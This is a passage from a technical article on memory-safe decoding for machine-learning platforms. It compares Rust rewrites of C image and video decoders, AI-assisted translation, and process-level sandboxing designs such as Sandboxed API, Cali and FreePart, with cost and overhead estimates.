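The port was also slower than dav1d. *Optimizing rav1d, an AV1 Decoder in Rust* (Crane and Sen, 2024) reports that the safe version was at one point about 11 per cent slower, and that optimisation reduced this to under 6 per cent. Bounds checks caused less of the slowdown than one might expect. The first mechanical translation was 3.8 per cent slower than dav1d, and was still 3 per cent slower when the team used a modified compiler that left out the checks. The rest of the slowdown had many small causes, such as buffers that Rust filled with zeros before use and functions that needed more temporary memory.

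The developers could often reduce the time spent on the checks. A loop that processes 1,000 pixels might check its position 1,000 times. If the programmer first takes a section of exactly 1,000 pixels, one check before the loop is enough, and the compiler can remove the others.

The 6 per cent figure makes Rust look slightly better than it is, because both decoders use the same assembly, which takes about half of rav1d's running time. The Rust code must therefore be about 12 or 13 per cent slower than the C it replaced. But dav1d itself ran about 3 per cent slower when the team compiled it with version 18 of the Clang compiler instead of version 17.

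By May 2025 the gap was about 5 per cent, which *$20,000 rav1d AV1 Decoder Performance Bounty* (Aas, 2025) still described as a problem for potential users. Prossimo offered $20,000 to anyone who could help close it, in a contest running until 31 December 2025 (Prossimo's *rav1d AV1 Decoder $20,000 Performance Bounty Contest Official Rules*). A 5 per cent gap would hardly matter for a chatbot that decodes a short clip and then runs a large model on it, but it might matter for a training run in which the GPUs wait for decoded video.

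### A faster decoder for PNG

A Rust decoder can also be faster than the C one it replaces. Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, has used the Rust library image-png by default to decode PNG images since August 2025. Chromium's developers later removed the setting that switched back to the old decoder (*[rust png] Remove `kRustyPngFeature` and chrome://flags/#rusty-png*). image-png contains no `unsafe` code (docs.rs' *PNG Decoder/Encoder*).

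*Rust PNG crate gets even faster, used by GNOME and Chromium* (Shnatsel, 2026) compares image-png, a Rust library, with libpng, the standard C library, on 2,848 images. On an AMD desktop processor, image-png decoded an average of 411 million pixels a second and libpng 218 million. On an Apple M4, the figures were 388 million and 208 million. The results come from the Rust project's own blog, but someone else assembled the images. Chromium already used a specially optimised decompression library, so image-png needed further work to match its decoding speed.

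The language alone doesn't explain the difference. image-png was new code designed for Rust, while rav1d inherited a design that suited C. Blend2D's *High-Performance PNG Codec* objects to treating PNG speed as a question of programming language, and announces a decoder for a C++ graphics library that its developers describe as much faster than the alternatives. Still, the comparison of image-png with libpng shows that a memory-safe decoder need not be slow, at least for a simple format.

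### New bugs, new tests and a second copy

A rewrite can lose behaviour that users rely on, including undocumented behaviour. To replace libpng in Chromium, image-png had to report errors in damaged files the same way libpng did. Its developers also fixed a bug that appeared only when data arrived in unusually sized pieces. They found few other problems because they had already been testing the library on tens of thousands of real images.

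Ubuntu has had more trouble replacing basic commands, such as those for copying and deleting files, with Rust versions. According to Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026), the new tools drew 44 security advisories, though none of the flaws was a memory error, the kind Rust is designed to prevent.

A machine-learning team that changes its JPEG decoder should also measure its model's accuracy again, particularly if it trained the model on pictures from the old decoder. The JPEG standard lets decoders round slightly differently, so two correct decoders can produce different pixels from the same photograph, though most models will tolerate the difference.

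A Rust port also needs maintenance. dav1d's developers keep improving it, and someone has to bring each useful change into rav1d. Keeping the same assembly makes this easier, which was one of the project's aims. Until every program has moved to a Rust port, the C version needs security fixes too. Each new format also needs its own port. *Rav2d*, a port of the decoder for AV1's successor AV2, follows rav1d's method and also shares the hand-written assembly with the C version.

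### What a mid-sized decoder might cost

These estimates cover five years for a decoder with 20,000 lines of C. They assume that a developer costs $20,000 a month including overheads, that the work goes at the same pace as on rav1d, and that the assembly stays as it is. The allowances for testing and maintenance are guesses.

| Work | Assumption | Person-months | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port | 0.4 person-months per thousand lines | 8 | $160,000 |
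| Extra testing and review | A quarter of the port | 2 | $40,000 |
| Copying changes from the C version | One day a week for five years | 12 | $240,000 |
| Total | | 22 | $440,000 |

Maintaining a rewritten library takes more work than porting it. A decoder for a format that no longer changes would need much less maintenance, as would a project that abandons its C version.

The port comes to $8 per line. Wallach quotes an industry estimate of $1 trillion for a billion lines, which is $1,000 per line, or 125 times as much. Part of the difference may be that dav1d had good tests and a stable interface, which many old systems lack. The trillion-dollar figure is a poor guide to the cost of porting another decoder, which would be more like dav1d than like a bank's accounting system.

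At rav1d's rate, rewriting all 1.5 million lines of FFmpeg would take 600 person-months and cost $12 million, not counting maintenance. Rewriting only a few of its decoders is more realistic.

### Machine translation

Wallach's DARPA programme, TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust), aims to produce Rust of the quality and style that a skilled developer would write (DARPA, *TRACTOR*). Six teams began work in June 2025, and one of them, a group of four universities, received $5 million (Barrett-Wilt, 2025, *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future*). The first evaluation used small C programs written for the purpose, and Wallach considered it too early to say which teams were ahead.

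Older translators such as c2rust produce Rust that runs but is nearly all `unsafe`. The TRACTOR teams are trying different ways to improve on that. Intel's tool adds a line to the translated code that forbids `unsafe`, so the compiler rejects any translation that contains it and the tool tries again. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* describes a translator that combines language models with conventional program analysis to improve the code in small steps. It also describes a separate tool that checks correctness.

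*SafeTrans* (Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues, 2026), a study outside TRACTOR, tested how well six language models translated 2,653 C programs into Rust. The best, GPT-4o, translated 54 per cent successfully at first and 80 per cent after repairing its mistakes. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these figures are a poor guide to current models. The study also found that some kinds of vulnerability in the C code survived in the Rust translation, and this finding may hold for longer.

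Showing that the translation does the same job is harder. Wallach's example is a program that greets the user by a name typed after the command. If the user types no name, the C version may crash. c2rust preserves the crash, while a human translator would probably print a greeting with a blank where the name should go. The human's version is better but not equivalent, so somebody has to decide which differences are acceptable. This is difficult with old code, which often has few tests and no specification apart from the code itself.

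Decoders are easier to check because they take a file and return pixels. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Google used *differential fuzzing* when it had AI translate giflib, a C library for GIF images. The tester gives both versions the same altered files and investigates any file on which they disagree. A few disagreements are desirable, because the Rust version should reject files that make the C version overflow a buffer. The Rust giflib was as fast as the original, but the project showed that AI translations still need human supervision. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* presents the rewrite as a way to deal with memory flaws in the library.

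AI has made the first version of a rewrite far cheaper:

- Stenberg (2026), in *Actual curl rewrites in rust*, discusses two AI rewrites of curl, the widely used C program for transferring files that he maintains. One reportedly cost $8,600. At rav1d's pace that sum would pay for about a thousand lines of C, and curl is many times larger.
- Bun (2026), which makes software for running JavaScript, moved its own code from Zig to Rust. Zig, like C, largely leaves memory management to the programmer. Botmonster Tech gives the size as 535,000 lines and the time as 11 days. Anthropic owns Bun, and the developers used one of its models before release.
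- GitHub moved the software behind its Copilot programming agent from TypeScript to Rust in about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests (InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite*, 2026). The result was 800,000 lines of Rust. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, writes that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before AI agents. TypeScript was already memory-safe, so this case is evidence about cost and not about memory errors.

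Stenberg doubts that this solves the main problem. The models had trained on curl's code for years, and they could use its thorough documentation and thousands of tests. He thinks curl's value comes from years of decisions, bug reports and corrections, which a new project has to keep up with, and that writing the code once was never the hard part. In *Anthropic's Rust Rewrite Shows Where the Real Work in AI-Driven Migrations Lives*, Smith (2026) similarly concludes from Anthropic's move of one of its main services from Python to Rust that generating code is becoming easier than proving that it works.

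The estimate for the mid-sized decoder supports them. If AI cut the cost of the port by 90 per cent, from $160,000 to $16,000, the five-year total would fall by only a third, to $296,000. The saving may be larger, because AI can also help with testing and maintenance. But if a library has few tests, someone has to write them first.

### Keeping the C code and adding checks

C and C++ developers can get some of Rust's protection by recompiling their existing code or changing the software around it, which usually takes much less work than a rewrite.

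Android's memory allocator, Scudo, surrounds large blocks with *guard pages*, which are stretches of memory the program isn't allowed to touch. They would have crashed the program before the overflow in CrabbyAVIF could damage other data, and Vander Stoep writes that they made the flaw impossible to exploit. They also helped Google find it, although the crash reports didn't at first show that an overflow was the cause. Guard pages do less for small blocks. The 921,600-byte buffer in the JPEG example would probably get them, but the 2,400-byte colour plane in the vLLM attack probably would not.

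A *hardened standard library* adds bounds checks to C++ containers such as `std::vector`, a list that can grow. Developers turn it on with a compiler setting. It can protect parts of a C++ library like libheif, but it doesn't check raw pointers. It wouldn't help FFmpeg's C decoders, because C has no such containers.

*Bounds-checking compilers* can also cover pointers. With Clang's `-fbounds-safety` option, which Apple developed, the programmer annotates a pointer with the name of the variable that holds its buffer's length, and the compiler inserts the checks. Developers can add the annotations one file at a time, but a large library needs many of them, and the option doesn't prevent use-after-free errors.

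Fil-C, a compiler by Filip Pizlo, offers the most complete protection for existing C code. It keeps a hidden record of which block of memory each pointer may use, and checks every access against that record. It also prevents the program from reusing a freed block while an old pointer to it remains. Many C programs need few changes, though they can run several times slower. The bigger obstacle for a machine-learning platform is that Fil-C code can't share a process with ordinary compiled code. Python couldn't load a Fil-C version of libjpeg unless Python itself, NumPy and PyTorch were also compiled with Fil-C, and Nvidia's closed-source libraries can't be. The libjpeg decoder would therefore have to run as a separate program.

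All these checks, like Rust's, stop the program when they detect an error, so an attacker can still use the flaw to crash a service. Wallach, whose programme exists to offer an alternative, lists hardened allocators, sandboxing and fuzzing among a dozen existing defences under the heading "We've tried everything!" The heading is too dismissive, because a hardened allocator protected Android from the one dangerous overflow in its Rust code.

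### New code first, or old decoders first

Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) argues that developers should write new code in a safe language and mostly leave old code alone. People find and fix flaws as code ages, so new code contains more of them. In Android, new code has 7.4 times as many vulnerabilities per line as five-year-old code. Rewriting old code would take effort away from new code, which needs it most, and could introduce new bugs.

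Android's record supports this. Its memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50, according to The Hacker News, and Vander Stoep reports that their share of all Android vulnerabilities first fell below 20 per cent in 2025. Google also had to roll back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as similar C++ changes, and Rust changes spent 25 per cent less time in review. The comparison uses changes of similar size from an overlapping group of developers, but those developers may have used C++ for the harder tasks.

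The policy helps a machine-learning platform less, because PyTorch's developers could write their next component in Rust but don't write libjpeg or FFmpeg. Age also protects a decoder less than Google's figure would lead one to expect. Several of the FFmpeg flaws that depthfirst's agent found were about 20 years old, though code of that age would have about 3,000 times fewer vulnerabilities than new code if the number kept falling 7.4-fold every five years. The decline depends on how hard people search for flaws, and AI has made searching much easier. Old decoders for obscure formats such as MagicYUV may also never have had much scrutiny.

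In *The Great Refactor*, Bradley and Sastry propose using AI to rewrite important open-source libraries in Rust, starting with those that are widely used but understaffed. Wallach would begin with parsers, the code that reads complex data formats. He attributes perhaps 80 per cent of CVEs to hand-written C and C++ parsers, though he calls the figure arguable.

Google does both. It has replaced Chromium's parsers for PNG, JSON and web fonts. Google's *Bringing Rust to the Pixel Baseband* describes a Rust parser in the Pixel 10's modem that reads replies from DNS, the internet's address directory, before the older C and C++ code can. The parser added about 371 kilobytes, according to TechSpot, and left the rest of the modem's software in place. Android still has old decoders that need rewriting. In December 2026 Google fixed an out-of-bounds write in its decoder for MPEG-2, a video format from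 the 1990s, that could have let an attacker run code without any action by the user (RodHat's *Android 17 QPR2*, 2026).

For a machine-learning platform, the best candidates for rewriting are decoders for small formats such as PNG, GIF and BMP. These decoders have plenty of test files and little assembly, and their formats rarely change, which reduces the largest cost in the estimate. FFmpeg supports hundreds of formats, contains a lot of assembly and changes constantly. A platform that needs its video decoders now will have to keep the C code and sandbox it.

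## Running a library in its own process

An operator can put a sandbox around the whole model server or around the decoder alone. Most ready-made sandboxes are built for the whole server. They protect the machine and its other users, but leave the decoder and the model in the same sandbox.

### A boundary around the whole server

The usual choice is a *container*, a group of processes with its own view of the machine's files, network and other processes. Containers start quickly, but they share the host's *kernel*, the core of the operating system. Programs use *system calls* to ask the kernel to open files, send data or start other programs. A flaw in how the kernel handles these calls can let an attacker escape the container and reach the host. Google Cloud's *gVisor* describes one such flaw in Linux, which an employee of the security company Palo Alto Networks found.

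gVisor, a sandbox that Google developed, sits between the container and the kernel. It handles the program's system calls itself, in code written in Go, and makes only a restricted set of calls to the real kernel. None of the program's calls goes straight through to the host, according to gVisor's *Security Model*.

A small virtual machine instead gives each workload its own kernel. Amazon built Firecracker for this purpose and uses it in its cloud services Lambda and Fargate (*Firecracker*). AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says the start-up time is under 125 milliseconds. At launch Firecracker didn't support GPUs, so it suited a decoder better than a model server. gVisor now supports GPUs (gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents*), so a whole model server can run inside it.

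If a vLLM server inside gVisor had received the malicious JPEG2000 video, the attacker would still have controlled the API server and could have reached users' requests and the model's files. gVisor would have separated the attacker from the host and from other customers' containers. gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* uses the same boundary, so flaws whose effects stay inside one sandbox generally get no CVE number. This boundary suits a cloud company, which mainly wants to keep its customers apart, but the model's owner also needs one between the library and the learning engine.

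### What PyTorch, TensorFlow and vLLM advise

The *Security Policy* shipped with PyTorch 2.6.0 recommends running untrusted models in a sandbox. For untrusted inputs, such as users' photographs, it recommends minimal permissions, up-to-date libraries and input checks, most of which concern text. Updating could not protect vLLM users until there was a release with the repaired FFmpeg.

TensorFlow's security policy is more specific. It lists eight formats, including PNG, BMP, GIF and WAV, as safe to accept from untrusted sources, based on the security history of TensorFlow's libraries. It advises developers to use a sandbox for untrusted data in any other format, which includes ordinary JPEG photographs, but doesn't specify whether the sandbox should hold the whole program or only the decoder. TensorFlow doesn't treat flaws in parsing these other formats as vulnerabilities.

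vLLM's *Security* concentrates on the network and on resource limits. It recommends an isolated network and a reverse proxy, a server in front of vLLM that passes on only permitted requests. By default vLLM rejects images above about 179 million pixels and downloads above 256 MB, which stops files that would fill the memory. It would not have stopped an overflow in a video frame of 150 by 64 pixels. Operators can also list the domains from which vLLM may fetch media. That would hinder an attacker who sends a link, but the guide's own example allows GitHub and Wikimedia's upload server, both of which host files from the public. The guide does not suggest moving the decoder out of the API server.

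### One sandboxed call, step by step

Sandboxed API is Google's tool for running a C or C++ library in its own process. Many teams at Google were already using it when the company open-sourced it (Google, *Open-sourcing Sandboxed API*, 2019), and internal projects run it in production (Google, *What is Sandboxed API?*).

Google's *Sandboxed API Explained* describes the parts of this arrangement. The *host code* is the program that uses the library, for example to decode a picture. The library runs in a second process, the *worker*. An object in the host code offers nearly the same functions as the library, but forwards each call to a *stub* in the worker, which calls the real function. The two processes exchange requests and data through *inter-process communication* (IPC). Google's tools generate the object and the stub. The developer writes a policy for the library and adapts the code that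 calls it.

If torchvision used Sandboxed API for libjpeg, one call would go roughly like this:

1. **Start the worker.** The host starts a process that contains libjpeg and the stub. The simplest and safest way is to run a program that is sandboxed from the outset, according to Google's *Getting started with Sandbox2*. (Sandbox2 is the layer of Sandboxed API that does the confining.)
2. **Drop privileges.** The worker gets a private view of the file system, containing only what the policy lists, and no network. It also sets a flag that prevents it from gaining privileges later by running a more privileged program. Lecture slides by the Stanford computer scientist Boneh explain that this has to happen before the next step.
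3. **Apply the system-call filter.** The host sends the policy to the worker, which applies it to itself. From then on, the kernel checks every system call the worker makes.
4. **Pass the file.** The host reserves memory in the worker and copies the JPEG's bytes there.
5. **Decode.** The host asks for the decoding function. The stub calls it, and libjpeg writes the pixels into the worker's own memory.
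6. **Return the result.** The host copies the pixels into its tensor.
7. **Check the result.** The host looks for errors, and checks the image's dimensions before it relies on them.
8. **Discard or reuse the worker.**

The *system-call filter* in step 3 lists the requests a process may make to the operating system, which enforces the list. A decoder needs very few. The tightest policy in Google's *Sandbox2 Explained* allows only reads from standard input and writes to standard output, and the sandbox ends the process if it tries anything else. In the vLLM attack, the intruder wanted to run commands on the server, which normally requires asking the operating system to start another program. A decoder doesn't need to do that, so the filter can forbid it.

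The filter can check each system call's number and arguments, but it can't check a file name, because that argument is only a pointer to the name. The private file system in step 2 instead controls which files the process can open. Discourse's decoder ran in its own process but lacked such limits.

A policy for one library can also be tighter than a policy for a whole program. A model server has to open network connections and read the weights from disk, so a policy for the whole server must allow both.

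### Copying data and checking it

An address in the host's memory isn't valid in the worker's, so the programmer marks each pointer to show whether its data should be copied before the call, after it, both times or not at all, as Google's *Variables Guide* explains. In Google's example with zlib, a compression library, the code grows from 12 lines to 22.

libjpeg is more awkward because torchvision asks it for one row at a time. A direct conversion would cross the boundary 480 times for a photograph 480 pixels high. A developer can avoid this by writing a small wrapper function that runs the whole loop inside the worker, so that the host makes a single call.

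A careless check in step 7 can bring the overflow back. Suppose a compromised worker reports an image of 640 by 480 pixels, and the host reserves 921,600 bytes. The worker then gives the length of the pixel data as 5 million bytes. If the host copies that many bytes, it overruns its own buffer in the process that holds the tensor. The host has to calculate the length itself and reject dimensions above a fixed limit.

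Google's zlib example, which leaves out error handling for brevity, shows how easily a host can use a number from the worker without checking it. The host resizes its output to a length it reads back from the worker. The output is a C++ string, so it won't overflow, but a compromised worker could make it grow to about 4 GB.

### Cali: letting the compiler split the program

Adapting every call by hand takes time and requires the developer to understand how the program uses the library. *Cali* (Bauer and Rossow, 2021) presents a compiler tool that does most of this automatically. The tool needs the program's source code, but only the compiled form of the library. The developer names the library and lists its permissions.

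The difficult part is finding out which memory the two sides share. Cali uses a *program dependence graph*, a map of how data can flow through the program:

1. It makes a node for each value in the program, and connects two nodes if data can flow from one to the other.
2. It marks the memory that each call to the library can reach through its arguments.
3. It follows the connections backwards to the places where the program allocated that memory.
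4. It changes those allocations to use a region that both processes can access. The rest of the program's memory stays private.

Many parts of a program may allocate memory through the same function. Suppose a function creates two records, and the program passes only the second to the library. Sharing everything the function creates would expose the first record too. Cali instead copies the function, makes the copy allocate shared memory, and uses it only for the second record. When Cali can't tell from the graph which memory to share, it shares too much rather than too little, which keeps the program working but weakens the protection.

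Bauer and Rossow measured three programs:

| Program | Isolated library | Allocations shared | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageMagick (images) | Ghostscript | 28 of 36,101 | At most 2.2% per conversion |
| socat (network connections) | OpenSSL | 15 of 3,787 | 6.5% for a 1 MB file, almost none from 50 MB |
| FileZilla (file transfer) | SQLite | 48 of 18,798 | 2–6% at start-up, but 30% with 1,000 queued downloads |

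At most 0.4 per cent of allocations were shared, though the paper's abstract presents this as a fraction of memory. The two can differ because a single allocation can hold an entire picture. A better sign of safety is that the library couldn't reach any of the program's function pointers.

A library call through Cali takes an extra 3.1 microseconds (µs), and starting the worker takes 2.2 milliseconds. FileZilla slows down when its queue is long because it calls SQLite separately for every cell of a table. socat made about 42,000 library calls a second, which at 3.1 µs each adds 0.13 seconds of processor time per second. The network was the bottleneck for large transfers, so they didn't slow down, but a server with no idle processor time would.

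Two students who didn't know the source code isolated four of the programs in about 32 minutes each. That is far less than the few days per library that Bauer and Rossow quote for RLBox, which requires changes to the source code.

Cali protects less than Sandboxed API in two respects. If the library's process crashes, the whole program stops, whereas a host that uses Sandboxed API can start a new worker. Because the memory is shared, a compromised library could also change a value after the program checks it but before the program uses it. A stricter mode makes the shared memory read-only for the library between calls, which raises the overhead per call to 8 µs. Copying the data avoids the problem if the host checks and uses its own copy.

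Cali works on programs whose libraries are specified at build time. Python loads its libraries at run time, so using Cali on a machine-learning platform would need further work that Bauer and Rossow didn't attempt.

### What the crossing costs

A simple formula gives the extra time once a worker is running:

added time = calls × cost per call + bytes moved ÷ copy speed

For example, a colour image of about 870 by 650 pixels is 1.7 MB when decoded, and the compressed file is small enough to ignore. The assumed time per call is 10 µs, about three times Cali's figure to allow for slower message passing, and the assumed copy speed is 5 GB a second.

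| How the image crosses | Calls | Data moved | Calls cost | Copying costs | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoded in one call | 1 | 1.7 MB | 0.01 ms | 0.34 ms | 0.35 ms |
| Whole image crosses 200 times | 200 | 340 MB | 2 ms | 68 ms | 70 ms |
| 200 calls, image copied once | 200 | 1.7 MB | 2 ms | 0.34 ms | 2.34 ms |
| 200 calls on shared memory | 200 | None | 2 ms | None | 2 ms |

The second row could describe a program that sandboxes every image operation separately and sends the picture between processes each time. Copying takes nearly all of the 70 milliseconds. Grouping related functions in one process, as FreePart does, lets the picture stay there between operations, which avoids most of the copying time.

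Decoding alone belongs in the first row. This image would take about 2.6 milliseconds to decode at the speed Shnatsel reported for libpng on an AMD processor, so the sandbox's 0.35 milliseconds would add roughly 13 per cent. A chatbot user who waits a second or more for an answer won't notice the extra time.

Training is more demanding, since a run that reads 10,000 such images a second would need 3.5 more processor cores for the crossings between processes. But PyTorch's data loader can already decode images in separate worker processes, which developers use for speed, and a run that does this already has much of the overhead. Those workers have the main program's privileges and no system-call filter. Reducing their privileges and adding a filter would add little processing time.

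### A fresh worker or a shared one

A service can start a new worker for every file or keep one running for many. Reusing a worker saves start-up time, but if an attacker has taken it over, it may then receive other people's files.

If one user uploads a malicious image and gains control of the worker, and the next user uploads a passport photograph, the attacker's code can read the photograph or replace its pixels before they reach the model. The worker has no network connection, but the code can return the photograph as the decoded form of the attacker's next upload. The attacker can then view a thumbnail or ask the model to describe the picture. Google's *Transactions Guide* warns of this danger, using ImageMagick as its example, and advises against reusing a sandbox for multiple runs when the data is sensitive.

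Based on Cali's start-up time and the formula above, a fresh worker would add about 2.6 milliseconds per image. That delay is acceptable for most services that handle private uploads. A new Firecracker virtual machine for each image could take up to 125 milliseconds. A worker that has to load Python and Pillow first would also be slower.

Many programs reduce startup time by loading the library once and then *forking*, which creates a new process by copying the existing one. The copy includes everything in memory, so the original must not hold passwords or users' data when it forks.

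For the training run with 10,000 images a second, starting a new worker for each image would occupy another 22 processor cores. Replacing each worker after 1,000 images cuts that to a fiftieth of one core. But one malicious file could then alter up to 999 later images handled by the same worker, including images from other sources. Using a separate worker for each source would limit the damage to that source.

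Sandboxed API can automatically restart a crashed worker and repeat the failed call, which is useful if the failure was an accident. If the file is malicious, each repeat gives the attacker another guess at the memory addresses, and the vLLM attack needed only about eight guesses. Forked workers make guessing easier because they all inherit the same addresses from the original process. A service that accepts files from strangers should reject a file that crashes the worker, record the crash and start the next worker as a new program so that its addresses are randomised again.

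## Splitting a machine-learning program into processes by stage

A sandboxed JPEG decoder needs to send each picture across the process boundary only once. Many machine-learning programs then run the same picture through dozens of other library functions, any of which may have a flaw. FreePart, which Ahad and colleagues built for such programs, groups library functions by what they do with data and runs each group in its own process.

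### An exam that a student tries to regrade

The main example is OMRChecker, an open-source Python program that grades multiple-choice exams. It opens each scanned answer sheet with OpenCV's `imread()`, finds the student's marks, compares them with the teacher's answers and writes the scores to a file. A variable called `template` holds the coordinates of the boxes where students mark their answers.

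A student could submit an image that exploits CVE-2017-12597, a flaw in `imread()` that lets an attacker write to memory. Because `imread()` normally shares its memory with `template`, the image can change the coordinates where OMRChecker looks for answers. OMRChecker might then, for example, read every B as an A on every sheet in the batch. A second flaw, in the display function `imshow()`, lets the student crash the program.

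### Sorting functions by data flow

Ahad and colleagues examined 56 popular programs and found that all of them load data, process it, and then display or store the result. Some programs, such as those that handle video, repeat the loading and processing stages for each frame. Each stage reads what the previous one produced but doesn't change it.

FreePart therefore sorts functions by where their data comes from and where it goes:

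| Type | Data flow | Examples | Functions in OMRChecker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading | File or device to memory | `imread()`, `json.load()` | 3 |
| Processing | Memory to memory | `GaussianBlur()`, `warpPerspective()` | 75 |
| Displaying | To or from objects on the screen | `imshow()` | 6 |
| Storing | Memory to file or device | `imwrite()` | 2 |

OpenCV alone has 1,405 functions, so FreePart sorts them automatically. It first uses *static analysis*, which examines code without running it, to look for system calls that read or write files and devices, assignments from one variable to another, and code that uses windows on the screen. This analysis can miss data that flows through pointers or indirect function calls. FreePart then uses *dynamic analysis*, running the libraries' own tests and examples and recording what each function does.

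Some functions don't clearly belong to one type. TensorFlow's `get_file()` downloads data, writes it to a temporary file and reads it back, so it seems to store data as well as load it. FreePart ignores the temporary file and classes the function as loading. Programs use `cvtColor()`, which converts a picture's colours, at several stages, so FreePart runs it in whichever process is already handling the picture.

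### One answer sheet, five processes

OMRChecker itself runs in a host process, and FreePart adds four worker processes, one for each type of function. An answer sheet passes through them as follows:

1. OMRChecker starts and fills in `template`, which stays in the host's memory.
2. OMRChecker calls `imread()`. FreePart intercepts the call and forwards it to the loading process.
3. This call ends the start-up stage, so FreePart makes `template` read-only.
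4. The loading process decodes the sheet. It returns a short reference that identifies the process and the buffer, and keeps the pixels.
5. OMRChecker passes the reference to a processing function. The processing process copies the pixels directly from the loading process.
6. Further processing functions use the copy that is already there.
7. OMRChecker calls the displaying or storing functions, which run in the last two processes.

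Ahad and colleagues call steps 4 and 5 *lazy data copy*. Without it, the pixels would go from the loading process to the host and then to the processing process, even though OMRChecker often doesn't read them in between.

If the student's image exploits `imread()`, the attacker controls the loading process but can't write to `template`, which is in another address space. The flaw in `imshow()` can crash only the display process, which FreePart can restart. As a second barrier, at every change of stage FreePart makes the protected data created in the previous stage read-only. Each process's system-call filter prevents an attacker inside it from removing this setting with `mprotect`, a system call that changes memory permissions.

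Each worker process has its own system-call filter, which allows every call that any function in its group needs. For OpenCV, the filters allow 43 system calls for loading, 22 for processing, 56 for displaying and 27 for storing. Some functions need `mprotect`, or the network call `connect`, only the first time they run. FreePart runs every function once before it applies the filters, so it can leave these calls out.

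These filters are much looser than a filter for a single decoder would be. A function needs about six system calls on average, but a compromised `imread()` can use all 43 that the loading process allows. These include `bind`, `listen` and `recvfrom`, which let a process accept network connections and receive data. Decoding a scanned answer sheet requires none of the three. The process can also call `openat`, which opens files. FreePart checks which file or device certain calls act on, but it lacks a private file system like the one in Google's Sandbox2, so a compromised loading process could probably read any file that the user's account can.

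### The alternatives

Ahad and colleagues applied five other ways of protecting a program to OMRChecker and timed them on the same batch of sheets.

| Design | Processes | Messages | Data moved | Time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only memory, no split | 1 | 0 | None | 54.1 s | One crash stops everything |
| Program split by hand, functions only | 3 | 169 | 0.1 GB | 54.3 s | `imread()` still shares memory with `template` |
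| Program split automatically after the user marks variables, functions and data | 5 | 6,854 | 21.9 GB | 88.8 s | Slow |
| Whole library in one process | 2 | 12,411 | Almost none | 54.9 s | A flaw in one function exposes all the others |
| One process per function | 87 | 12,411 | 42.7 GB | 121.8 s | Very slow |
| FreePart | 5 | 12,411 | 0.4 GB | 55.6 s | 75 of the 86 functions share a process |

Running each function in its own process gives the strongest separation, but every call has to send the image to another process and back. A single 1.7 MB image needs 203 transfers, which move 355 MB in total. FreePart moves about a hundredth as much data because the image stays in the processing stage's process between calls.

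The table also gives a rough estimate of how long copying takes. The whole-library design and the one with a process per function exchange the same number of messages, but the second moves 42.7 GB more and takes 66.9 seconds longer, which suggests a copying speed of about 0.64 GB a second. At this speed, FreePart's 0.4 GB would take 0.6 seconds, and FreePart is in fact 0.7 seconds slower than the whole-library design. The previous section's estimate for a single sandboxed decode assumed 5 GB a second. At the slower rate, copying a 1.7 MB picture once would take 2.7 milliseconds instead of 0.34, which still wouldn't matter to a chatbot user but would matter in training.

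Google's Sandboxed API and Bauer and Rossow's Cali put the whole library in one process. This design would probably have stopped the attack on the coordinates too, provided the program didn't share `template` with the library. Ahad and colleagues object that an attacker who takes over `imread()` also controls `warpPerspective()`, which transforms each sheet before later functions look for marks. The same objection applies to a platform that puts its decoder and its model in one sandbox. OMRChecker takes about 1 per cent longer to run with FreePart, which separates loading from processing, than with the whole-library design.

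The FreePart paper also tested whether more than four groups would be better, by dividing 23 of OMRChecker's functions at random into between 5 and 25 groups. Going from four groups to five raised the average overhead 1.4-fold, mainly because of `rectangle()` and `putText()`, which draw rectangles and text on the answer sheet. OMRChecker calls these two functions repeatedly on the same image, which has to move between processes if they are in different groups. The test shows that careless splits add overhead, but not that four groups are best, because a developer could keep these two functions together and move a risky function elsewhere. FreePart allows such extra groups, but the developer has to define them by hand.

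### A drone that keeps flying

One of the test programs steers a drone that follows an object with its camera, and it opens the camera's pictures with `imread()`. A malicious picture can crash the program and make the drone fall, which is more serious than a crash in a grading program. It can also change the speed setting from 0.3 to −0.3, which makes the drone fly away from the object.

With FreePart, both attacks affect only the loading process, while the speed setting and flight controls are in the host. The drone gets no new pictures until the loading process restarts, but its user can still land it. An attacker who takes over the loading process without crashing it could still send the drone false pictures.

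### What the evaluation measured

Ahad and colleagues ran FreePart on 23 programs, of which eight mainly use OpenCV, three Caffe, eight PyTorch and four TensorFlow. FreePart stopped every attack they tried, and the programs' own tests still passed. Running times rose by an average of 3.68 per cent, ranging from 2.6 to 4.9 per cent. Without lazy data copy, the average increase was 9.7 per cent. The analysis that sorts the functions took about an hour per program.

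The FreePart paper reports that its attacks used 18 known vulnerabilities, but its table lists only 16, with 12 in OpenCV, four in TensorFlow and none in PyTorch. The table links these flaws to only nine of the 23 programs. A case study on an image viewer uses one more CVE. The tests are therefore good evidence that FreePart confines attacks through OpenCV, but weaker evidence for the PyTorch programs, most of which were used only to measure speed.

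The paper also reports that about 95 per cent of copies were lazy, but its counts for the individual programs add up to 1,170,660 lazy copies and 82,789 others, or 93 per cent lazy. In OMRChecker the share was only 77 per cent.

The test computer had a laptop processor, an Nvidia RTX 2060 graphics card and Ubuntu 18.04, which was already old when the paper appeared in 2023. Faster hardware could raise or lower the percentage overhead. If a new GPU cut 100 seconds of computing to 10 and the overhead stayed at 3.68 seconds, it would rise from 3.68 to 37 per cent of the computing time. A large language model does far more computing per input than most of these programs did, so copying would take a smaller share of its time.

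### Flaws in the stage that holds the model

FreePart runs the decoder that opens a malicious picture in a separate process from the model, but the model shares its process with all the other processing functions. That process contains 75 of the 86 functions in OMRChecker, and the neural-network layers in a PyTorch program. Nine of the 16 listed flaws, including two that allow code execution, are in processing functions. In the same group's study of 56 applications, the average program used about twice as many vulnerable processing functions as loading functions.

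Ahad and colleagues reply that an attacker there could achieve little, because the program is likely to overwrite any altered values as the calculation continues. They observed that tampering with the model during a computation "mostly leads to wrecking the result", but they give no figures.

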